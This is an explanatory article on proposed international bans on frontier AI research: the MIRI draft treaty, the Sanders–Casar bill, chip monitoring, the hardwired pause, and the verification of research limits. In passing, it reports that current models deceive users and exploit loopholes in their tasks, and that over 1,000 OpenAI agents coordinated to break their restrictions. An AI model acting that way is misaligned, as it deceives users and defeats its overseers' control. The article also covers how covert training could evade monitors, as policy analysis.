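# A long-term international ban on AI research and the comparison with nuclear power

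## What would a long-term ban on AI research prohibit, and who proposes one?

A long-term ban on AI research is a proposed agreement among many states to forbid, for a decade or more, work that would lead to artificial intelligence more capable than humans. No such agreement exists. Researchers at a few nonprofit organisations have drafted treaty texts, taking many of their proposed mechanisms from nuclear arms control. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 asking for a prohibition, and in September 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced a bill with a similar aim. Nuclear power has a longer history that can be compared with these plans. Governments at first forbade it to most actors, later licensed it, and in some countries restricted it again and then reopened it.

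The proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and superintelligence, meaning AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has yet built superintelligence, and most drafters want to stop work on frontier AI so that nobody reaches it by accident or in a race.

### How AI models improve

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Software runs the model on a very large body of text, code and images, compares its predictions with the actual data, and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, after each error. A large model has hundreds of billions to trillions of weights, as Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence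 Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. A ban on training alone would still allow inference, so people could keep using existing models.

Training runs are usually measured by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, they take. The total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. A thousand of them running at 40 percent of that speed for thirty days perform about 10²⁴ FLOP.

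Developers can make a better model in three ways. They can use more chips or run them for longer, gather more or cleaner data, or improve the algorithms, meaning the model's design and training method. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability, and it rises as algorithms improve.

Algorithms, the third input, are hard to restrict. Chips are expensive and countable, whereas a better algorithm may be a few pages of text, and researchers can often find it through experiments far smaller than a frontier training run. Suppose that states cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, as Scher and colleagues suggest. By their figures, gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁴, so the cap would have ruled it out. If researchers then find methods that need a fifth of the computation, developers could train an equally good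 model within the cap, and further improvements would allow better ones. Capability depends roughly on the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency with which developers use it, and a cap on training limits only the amount. Scher and colleagues therefore conclude that limits on training must be accompanied by limits on research.

### Four proposals that people often confuse

The mildest proposal is a short pause. In 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A pause of this length gives governments time to write rules, but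 chips, data and ideas continue to accumulate during it, and it ends on schedule even if the problem that prompted it remains unsolved.

A cap on training size lasts longer and is easier to check. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty in 2023 whose main provision was a global compute cap, which would prohibit developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation. The draft also called for negotiations on an international agency to enforce the cap. A cap need not have an end date, since the parties can loosen it by raising the limit. However, all AI work below the limit stays lawful, including research that makes small training runs more powerful.

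A ban on superintelligence forbids a result but specifies little about the steps toward it. The best-known example is the October 2025 statement published by the Future of Life Institute, an American advocacy organisation, and signed by tens of thousands of researchers, public figures and others. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". They did not specify a number of years. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti leads, proposed measures to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. Miotti has since made the same case in the general press, urging governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

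Forbidding a result is difficult because somebody has to recognise it in advance. A developer who trains a somewhat larger model does not know beforehand what it will be able to do, and an inspector knows even less. Drafters therefore tend to return to restricting things they can observe earlier, such as chips, training runs and research projects.

A ban on the research behind superintelligence goes furthest, and the MIRI draft of November 2025 spells one out in detail. The United States and China would lead it, with other states joining later. Besides its cap on training and its inspections of chips, the draft has an article on research, which MIRI's *Summary* sets out. The restricted areas include:

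- distributed or decentralised training, in which a developer spreads one run over many sites
- more powerful or more efficient AI chips, and methods of manufacturing them
- training methods for general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capability toward superintelligence, or dramatically cut the computation it needs

An international technical body would maintain this list. It could place a line of work under control, allowing it to continue with monitoring and review, or prohibit it outright, in which case no signatory may conduct, assist, encourage or share it. Research without these properties would remain unrestricted, as would narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation. MIRI cites as a precedent the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear information is secret from the moment it is produced, even if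 the person who produces it has never worked for the government.

The boundary would be hard to draw. A method that lets a university train a language model on a tenth of the usual budget is ordinary, useful computer science, but it also cuts the computation needed for a forbidden system. Scher and colleagues describe their restrictions as narrowly targeted, which seems fair as a statement of intent. But the third item on the list could cover much of what machine-learning researchers now publish, depending on how the technical body interprets "significantly" and "dramatically".

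Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until developers can proceed safely, which they expect to take "potentially decades". The signatories would hold a review conference every three years.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bring two of these proposals into American law. Its sponsors are Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and released the text on 23 September. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules and set up a process for reviewing models, which could happen within a year or take many.

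Under the bill, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A national law cannot bind other countries, so the bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence from being developed elsewhere.

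The Sanders bill's definition of superintelligence changed within three weeks, in a way that affects which systems it would ban. The 3 September summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that some models already on sale in 2026 met that test. The release that accompanied the bill, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead refers to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Both versions also include a separate test of whether a system is capable of disempowering humanity. The MIRI draft defines superintelligence even more narrowly, as AI that surpasses humans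 at all cognitive tasks, but its definition matters less because inspectors would count chips and FLOP.

The bill is less specific about research than the MIRI draft is. Casar said it would immediately halt certain dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans, which is one route to rapid progress. The sponsors' summaries list no forbidden topics for human researchers, although a pause on advanced development would presumably stop much of their work at companies while it lasted.

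### The case for a ban and the case against

The main argument for a ban is the risk of extinction. Scher and colleagues hold that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system reliable goals, that developers cannot determine a model's goals by inspecting its weights, and that current models still deceive users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent this. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences put at least a 10 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome if AI can outperform humans on all tasks. They argue that even a 10 percent risk is far higher than regulators accept in the nuclear industry. Once AI systems can do AI research themselves, they might go from human level to far above it in months or a few years, leaving little time to correct mistakes. Scher and colleagues want the ban to be international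 because of competition. They estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere might gain a couple of years. Sanders and Casar cite more recent events, especially the discovery in July 2026 that over 1,000 OpenAI agents had coordinated to break the restrictions on them. Such incidents are good evidence that companies contain their systems poorly, but they would also support strict licensing. The case for a ban instead of licensing depends on the further claim that no regulator would know what to require.

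A ban also has drawbacks, several of which Scher and colleagues concede. It would give up beneficial capabilities, surrender the American lead, burden industry and financial markets, expose sensitive information to foreign inspectors and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. The lost benefits grow every year, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand will judge a thirty-year halt very differently from someone who puts it at one in ten. Researchers who study safety by experimenting on ever newer models would lose much of their material, though the draft lets its technical body authorise some training runs for safety. Poorer countries also have reason to doubt a ban, because it could lock in the present distribution of chips and expertise. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed a less drastic option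 on 30 November 2026. Developers would keep superintelligence within a limit relative to human intelligence and raise the limit as confidence in safety grows. They would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI would stay free to build systems smarter than people, which supporters of a ban want to forbid.

### Where governments stand in late 2026

No major government has endorsed a long-term ban, and the American president opposes one. Speaking in Shenzhen on 19 November to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, Donald Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", though he conceded that the technology has "some bad elements". He said he worried that international rules would hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation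 of AI'* (2026). "SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general, so an American official who speaks of managing superintelligence may mean only ordinary chatbots.

The same caution applies to the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the United States and China. The two governments agreed to it in September, and the White House promised a meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After Trump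 met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

None of these steps limits training or research, but they resemble the first steps MIRI outlines toward a treaty. Those include secure channels between senior officials and, soon after, advance notice of major training runs. Bessent announced the channel but not advance notice. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that he also said Washington would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, so the two countries are still competing over capability while they cooperate on accidents.

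China is more open to international rules but no closer to supporting a ban. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI remains under human control. Xi has also promoted open-source AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). A research ban like the one MIRI proposes would stop signatories from sharing some of the methods that open-source developers publish.

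UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Barbados by calling for talks on a multilateral risk management framework, adding that the purpose was "not to stop innovation", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Campaigners find this approach too slow. In *Statement*, the Future of Life Institute's response to world leaders' speeches at the UN in September, Aguirre (2026) welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but asked for practical solutions.

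The Sanders–Casar bill is unlikely to pass. The Los Angeles Times, in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), reported that the Republican-controlled Congress had struggled to agree even on much weaker rules. The bill's supporters unexpectedly include current employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Several possible 2028 presidential candidates rushed to release their own AI plans in September. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, both said early in 2026 that they would favour slowing down if other countries did the same.

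The public appears more sympathetic to a ban than Congress is, though the evidence is thin. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published with the 2025 statement, nearly two thirds of American adults opposed developing superhuman AI before it is proven safe, or at all. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, and such a poll does not measure how many respondents would accept the drawbacks of a ban lasting decades. Sanders is trying to turn public unease into votes. On 2 December he called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor and again demanded a pause and a ban, according to Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026).

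## How would chips and large training runs be controlled?

Two detailed plans for a long-term ban begin with chips, because inspectors can count them. The MIRI draft would leave AI chips in use but require nearly all of them to be monitored. The "hardwired pause", which a group of academics proposed in October 2026, would stop factories from making chips suited to training and gradually replace the ones companies already own.

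### Finding, gathering and watching the chips

An Executive Council would govern the MIRI scheme. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could later admit other states with particular power over AI development. Scher and colleagues want the council to be small so that it can change the rules quickly. The technical body that maintains the list of restricted research would also coordinate the chip limits and inspections. The United States and China would each continue gathering their own intelligence, since neither is likely to rely on an international body to verify the other's compliance. Only signatories could own or operate AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence if left unsupervised, so other states would have little choice but to join.

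The signatories would first have to find the chips that companies and governments already own. Intelligence agencies and police would trace sales through the supply chain, require owners to report their holdings, look for unusual electricity use, follow up whistleblowers' tips and demand inspections of suspicious sites. Scher and colleagues think this step is necessary, though some planners would skip it because new chips will soon outnumber old ones. A secret project with 100,000 chips can train the same model whether those chips are 20 percent of the world's stock or 1 percent. They also think voluntary registration would not be enough, because each superpower would assume that the other was holding chips back.

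Owners would then move their chips into monitored facilities. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, so a faster chip counts as several. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would not affect home computers or most small laboratories, but it would affect a university with a large AI cluster. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onward to prevent smuggling.

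Inside the monitored facilities, the rules would depend on the size of the training run. The draft would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, which it calls the Strict Threshold. Developers would need approval for runs between that cap and the Monitored Threshold of 10²² FLOP, and inspectors would check that these runs used only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission. Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as best guesses. Nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, so they set the thresholds low and would let the parties change them.

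### What sixteen chips can do

At 40 percent of full speed, sixteen H100s perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that rate, 10²² FLOP takes about 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days. Reaching 10²⁴ takes a hundred times as long, about five years. The same arithmetic gives the times for larger groups of chips:

| H100s in use | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (the most allowed outside monitored sites) | 18 days | 5 years |
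| 960 (sixty groups of 16) | 7 hours | 30 days |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours |

The chip limit does little to enforce the lower threshold. Someone with 16 lawful, unmonitored chips could, in under three weeks, complete a training run large enough to require approval, and could do about twenty of them a year. Inspectors would learn of these runs only from an informant or the appearance of an unexplained model. This gap is probably tolerable, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 400 times as much computation as the lower threshold.

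The upper threshold is much harder to reach. An owner would have to run all 16 chips continuously for five years, and the resulting model would be comparable in training scale to those of 2024 and 2025. With 8-bit arithmetic, which Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates, it would take about two and a half years, because an H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in that format.

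Small owners could also pool their chips. Sixty groups of 16 chips would cost about $30 million and could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month if their owners managed to train one model together over the internet. Training over such slow connections is still inefficient, and the draft restricts research on distributed training partly to keep it that way.

A monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass the upper threshold in seven hours (last row of the table), so an inspector who visited once a month could easily miss a forbidden run. Large sites would therefore need continuous monitoring.

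### Telling training from inference

Inspectors also need to know whether chips are training a model or running one, which is called inference. In a large training run, thousands of chips adjust the same weights in step and exchange a great deal of data. Inference mostly runs on small groups of chips that send little data to one another. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), monitors can currently tell the two apart by their computational signatures, but the difference may fade as developers spend more computation on inference and on adapting finished models. Reinforcement learning already blurs the difference because much of the work is inference, with the model producing very large numbers of trial answers between adjustments to its weights.

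A cheating owner would also try to disguise the workload. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an explainer on the Alignment Forum, sets out three safeguards, any one of which might slow covert training substantially with today's algorithms:

- The owner proves that declared work accounts for more than 95 percent of the chips' computation or memory.
- Inspectors have the chips' memory wiped every few minutes, so that a training run loses its progress.
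- Inspectors rerun the declared model on the same inputs and compare the outputs, closely enough to cut the capacity for smuggling out hidden data below 0.01 percent.

The explainer reports no known prototype that met any of these standards. Scher and colleagues accept that the technology is immature, and they would start by giving inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips.

A cruder method needs no new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier AI companies and could read their internal messages and work logs. A project that employs hundreds of people is hard to hide from inspectors with that access. However, the companies would have to expose their trade secrets to a rival power, and the method covers only laboratories that the inspectors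 know about.

Manufacturers could build part of the enforcement into future chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which the manufacturer places many small security circuits in each chip. Each circuit generates a 128-bit random number, which the authority that controls the chip signs to create a licence. The circuit then checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer has fixed in the silicon. Each licence matches a new random number, so the chip's owner cannot reuse an old licence. The paper's calculation assumes two licences a day for each circuit, so the authority could disable the chip within hours if it stopped issuing them.

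Such a switch controls whether a chip runs but doesn't reveal what the chip computes, so inspectors would still have to detect misuse. It also does nothing about chips already sold. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that those chips will keep working through a substantial transition period, leaving a significant fraction of the world's computing capacity outside any hardware controls.

### The hardwired pause

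The hardwired pause is meant to rely less on monitoring. More than two dozen researchers from UC Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed it in a working paper in early October, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (2026). Factories would stop making training-capable chips and instead make inference-only chips, which would run finished models quickly but be impractical for training new ones. Owners would retire their old chips as the new ones arrived.

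Three of the researchers, the Berkeley economist Eichengreen, statistician Fithian and philosopher Holliday, summarised the plan for newspapers in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* (2026), which Mint ran in English as *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. They would allow some training to continue in "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could use training-capable chips for work that they declare and conduct openly. The preserves would serve a similar purpose to the MIRI draft's middle band of approved runs. The MIRI draft caps the size of those runs, but the newspaper article leaves open who would govern a preserve and how large it could be.

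Inference-only hardware had appeared on earlier lists of measures for halting AI, including one that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published in his newsletter. To train a model, a chip has to calculate how each weight should change and store the new value. Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict some of the operations this requires and specialise in those needed for inference. Designers could also make the chip run only models that had passed safety tests. An AI system running on such chips could not use them to train its successor, which would prevent one form of recursive self-improvement.

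The most restrictive version builds a single model into the silicon. Taalas, a Toronto company, already sells such a chip, the HC1, which contains Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with eight billion weights. Taalas says the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, 74 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, but nobody had tested these figures independently when AI Central's *Hardwired* reported them. Frontier models are far larger. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 of these chips. The HC1 also has a little ordinary memory for adapters, small add-ons that adjust a model's behaviour, so even a hardwired model is not completely fixed.

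Few companies want a chip that can run only one model, because better models appear every few months. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out that a pause would remove this drawback. If buyers believed the pause would last ten years, a cheap chip that ran only the best existing model would be a sensible purchase.

Chip makers have begun to specialise in inference, but not in a way that would help a ban. AI Central's *Tools For The Job* describes how Nvidia bought the inference unit of the chip company Groq for $20 billion in December 2025, and how AMD partnered with another chip maker, Cerebras, in July 2026. In both cases, one kind of chip generates the answer while ordinary graphics processors process the user's prompt, and those processors can also train models. Manufacturers have had no commercial reason to remove that ability.

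The plan's main assumption is that the United States and China both want to pause, provided that each can confirm that the other is doing so. The two need not trust each other. Holliday says that the United States could pause alone for a while and perhaps draw China in, but that the full ten years would require both countries. The estimate of "a decade or more" also depends on how quickly training methods become more efficient, so it is better read as a conditional projection than as a forecast.

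The plan also needs a reasonably complete census of existing chips. Fithian is optimistic about this because sales and tax write-offs of expensive equipment leave records, and a business that spends $10 million on computers will want the deduction. His argument works well for companies, but less well for a military that buys through front companies and pays no tax.

An incomplete census would matter less to the hardwired pause than to the MIRI draft, because the pause guards against larger violations. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading models of late 2026, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. Even if those chips were no faster than H100s, five months at 40 percent utilisation comes to about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, some 500 times MIRI's upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. A government that hid 5,000 H100s could pass that threshold in six days, but would need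 about eight years to match Astra's training run. Hidden chips on that scale would be tolerable under the hardwired pause, at least until better algorithms reduce the computation required.

### How long the supply chain would stay narrow

Both plans depend on how few companies can make advanced chips. The most important chipmaking machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuits on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them, and shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML buys its mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). High-purity quartz and refined rare earths also come from only a few places.

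A handful of governments could therefore restrict the supply of new chips, and the Netherlands already requires permits to export ASML's machines. *Building the Pause Button*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt, says the machines have remote kill-switches, mostly in case China invades Taiwan. Using the switches would be a drastic step, because the machines also make processors for phones and ordinary computers, and the hardwired pause would need them to make inference-only chips.

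China has the strongest motive to build its own supply chain, since American and allied export controls have cut it off from parts of the existing one. Fithian says China has come closer than any other country but is still some way off. Chinese firms can build the second-best type of lithography machine, but only with foreign components. Fithian thinks either superpower would struggle to build a complete supply chain secretly while the other's intelligence services were looking for it. If a superpower built one openly, other countries could slow it down considerably but might not be able to stop it.

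Over several decades these bottlenecks would probably loosen. A ban that denied chips to non-members would give them the same incentive to develop their own that export controls have given China. A determined state could also use older equipment, with many slower chips and more electricity, although a larger site is easier to spot. Because inference-only chips would come from the same factories as today's chips, the skills and machines needed to make training-capable ones would survive. A government that controlled such a factory could switch its production back, which is why Eichengreen and his co-authors want strict monitoring of chip fabrication. The present concentration of chip production is good evidence that states could control supply for perhaps ten years, but much weaker evidence that they could do so for the thirty or more that the MIRI draft might require.

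### Speed, cost and existing AI services

States could start the MIRI scheme sooner, since it uses existing chips and human inspectors. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests an even quicker first step, in which governments would require AI companies to use all their computing capacity for inference for outside customers. The hardwired pause would take longer, because engineers would have to design the new chips and factories produce them in volume. For the first few years, inspectors would still have to find and monitor the old chips, much as the MIRI draft proposes, so the advantage of the hardwired pause would come later.

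The length of that transition depends on how fast new chips arrive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, found in November 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. If factories could add inference-only capacity at the same rate, today's chips would make up 38 percent of the total after one year, 15 percent after two and 6 percent after three. Owners could then retire them without losing much capacity. This growth rate is optimistic, because factories do not yet make inference-only chips at scale.

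Retiring the old chips would lengthen breakout time, which is how long a state that leaves or breaks the agreement would need to obtain what the agreement forbids. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is weak on this point. A country that kept its chips could begin a forbidden training run almost at once, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if both the chips and the supply chain were destroyed. The breakout time under the hardwired pause would fall in between, because the factories would remain. The MIRI scheme also allows the stock of training-capable chips to grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that this growth lets a secret project reach the frontier sooner, even if everyone has complied until then.

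The hardwired pause would cost chip makers more. In March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive expected the company to sell at least $1 trillion of its two newest chip families through 2027, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Factories would have to stop making chips of that kind. Nvidia could sell inference-only chips to many of the same customers, so it would lose less than that. Data-centre owners would have to write off hardware early, though *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that AI chips lose value quickly anyway. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion, but its buildings and power connections would remain useful.

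Both plans would disrupt investments that assume continued progress. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate from The Information that Anthropic alone signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Fithian and Holliday maintain that the pause would not crash the American economy. The economic case in the newspaper article relies on continued income from inference and includes no figure for the losses. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* offers some support, arguing that present models could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped. Even if that is true of the economy as a whole, investors could still lose heavily if they paid for capabilities that nobody would be allowed to develop.

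People could keep using today's chatbots and coding assistants under either plan, but competition among their providers might suffer. David Bellamy, a researcher at an institute whose open-source model is about six months behind the leaders, told NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that a freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday concede that without regulation, the leading developers could become "privileged monopolists". Chips with one company's model built in would make the problem worse, since customers would have to buy new hardware to switch. Fixing a serious flaw in the model might also require new chips.

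Leaving present services alone is safe only if present models are safe to run. *The Closing Window* (2026), which describes a regime much like MIRI's, would permit inference on existing systems on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. If developers had already built a dangerous model before the ban began, inspectors would have to monitor inference too, including on small clusters. MIRI's limit of 16 chips would then be too high, because sixteen H100s have about 1,280 gigabytes of memory and a model with a trillion weights takes up about 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. A group that stole such a model could run it on hardware that MIRI's draft lets anyone own. Inference-only chips that accept only approved models would give better protection, but only after owners had retired their old chips.

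## Could a ban on research be checked without mass surveillance?

The MIRI draft's ban on restricted research would be harder to check than its limits on chips. The draft would direct most research checks at AI companies and several thousand specialists, and would not monitor the general public. These checks could work reasonably well against companies but less well against a secret state project. Critics expect dangerous AI to become so cheap to build that governments would eventually have to watch everybody to enforce the ban.

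### What would be illegal

A Research Controls division within the technical body would decide which restricted research to prohibit and which to let continue as controlled work, and would answer questions from researchers who were unsure. Each government would monitor the controlled work in its own country and punish anyone who did prohibited work.

The rule against assisting prohibited research would cover funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it. The list is long because a company in one country might hire someone in a second to operate chips in a third, and Scher and colleagues wanted each government to be responsible for its own part. Anyone who discovered a forbidden method by accident could report it through a secure channel.

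What counts is the likely effect of the work, whatever the researcher intended. Three cases show how hard that would be to judge.

A doctoral student might find a procedure that trains language models with a third less computation. Whether the draft prohibits it depends on whether a third counts as a "dramatic" saving. Other improvements fit the wording less well, such as FlashAttention, a 2022 technique that gives the same mathematical result as the standard calculation but uses the chip's memory more efficiently. It does not lower the FLOP a model needs, but it lets an owner get more training out of each chip. The draft is also unclear about methods that improve a finished model without changing its weights. Its definition of frontier methods leaves out prompting, while its commentary says the prohibition should cover better algorithms for inference.

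A hospital that trains a model to read scans would face fewer restrictions, because narrow applications stay legal. The draft's limits on training runs would still apply, with a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP if the hospital started from a general-purpose model that predated the agreement. Most medical models would probably stay well below these limits. But if the hospital's engineers invented a training method that also worked for general-purpose models, the division could restrict the method without restricting the scan-reading model.

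Safety research that also improves capability is the hardest case. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it also made chatbots far more useful. Under the ban, a similar discovery would probably count as at least controlled work. Safety researchers could then continue under review, with delays, but reviewers would have to guess the results of experiments before anyone had run them.

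### Who might break the ban, and how inspectors would look for them

Aaron Scher, the draft's lead author, took up the problem of checking in a later paper. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, leaves open where the boundary should lie and asks how governments could tell whether anyone had crossed it. He has three kinds of violator in mind:

- a state that runs a secret project, with competent security services and perhaps hidden data centres
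- an established AI company that generally obeys the law but whose permitted work lies close to the forbidden kind
- academics and other researchers with few resources, some of them ideologically motivated, who would probably make slow progress unless they found a wholly new approach

The paper lists 28 verification mechanisms in four groups. A few prevent violations rather than detect them, and Scher describes those as verification only in a loose sense.

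| What the group covers | Mechanisms | Examples | Precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers; inspections at short notice | The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30 percent of the sanctions it collects; the Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections of any site in a member state |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Resident auditors; advance review of research plans | The US nuclear regulator has kept inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978; ethics boards review experiments on people |
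| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code for unfamiliar methods; screening of what users ask models to do | AI companies already screen requests for prohibited uses |
| Spread of models and methods | 3 | Better security for algorithms and for models able to do AI research | In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, added intrusion software to its list |

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the best way to find covert projects. Larger projects have more people who could reveal them. The American securities regulator's whistleblower programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, and governments could set up something similar without new technology. Scher would also offer asylum to informants and their families, which matters more when the employer is a government.

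Inspections at short notice have a weaker record. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have no right to refuse one, but no government has ever demanded one. The MIRI draft would require access within 24 hours and allow up to 20 such inspections a year in each country. The Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States and China, as council members, could each block one on their own territory. Each country could learn something from the other's refusal and could also use its own intelligence services, but the provision is weakest against the two countries most able to cheat.

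Scher prefers automated checks for declared companies. An AI reviewer would read all the code at a company and report only suspected violations, so that foreign inspectors would not see the rest. Both governments would need to be sure that the reviewer had received all the code, that nobody could fool it and that it was accurate enough. Nobody has built a system that meets those conditions.

He also favors reviewing training runs for unfamiliar methods, which the draft already requires for medium-sized runs. Someone who develops a better algorithm in secret will want a large cluster to run it on, and the review could keep the algorithm off every cluster that inspectors monitor, but not off clusters they haven't found.

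Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a precedent shows that governments can adopt a measure, not that it will work. Some of the borrowed measures have poor records even in their original fields. American intelligence agencies, for instance, require polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher and colleagues include polygraphs anyway, arguing that a weak signal can still prompt a closer look.

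### How little equipment forbidden research needs

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett examined 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of training. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough detail, he estimated the total computation used in its experiments and the capacity of the hardware. A limit of 8 H100 GPUs would still have allowed about half of the innovations, and so would a limit on total computation equal to that used to train GPT-2 in 2019, roughly 10²¹ FLOP.

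The MIRI draft would let anyone keep sixteen H100 chips without monitoring. Scher calls a cluster of this size effectively undetectable. Running at 40 percent of full speed, it could perform 10²¹ FLOP in under two days. The experiments behind the transformer, the 2017 design that today's language models are based on, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which the same chips could perform in less than two hours.

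These figures could understate or overstate the computing power that research needs. Published papers leave out failed experiments, so the laboratories used more than Barnett could count. He also had no data on the closed models of companies such as OpenAI, and he did not study the later stages of training, where much recent progress has come from. But researchers who were short of chips would use them more carefully than the ones he studied.

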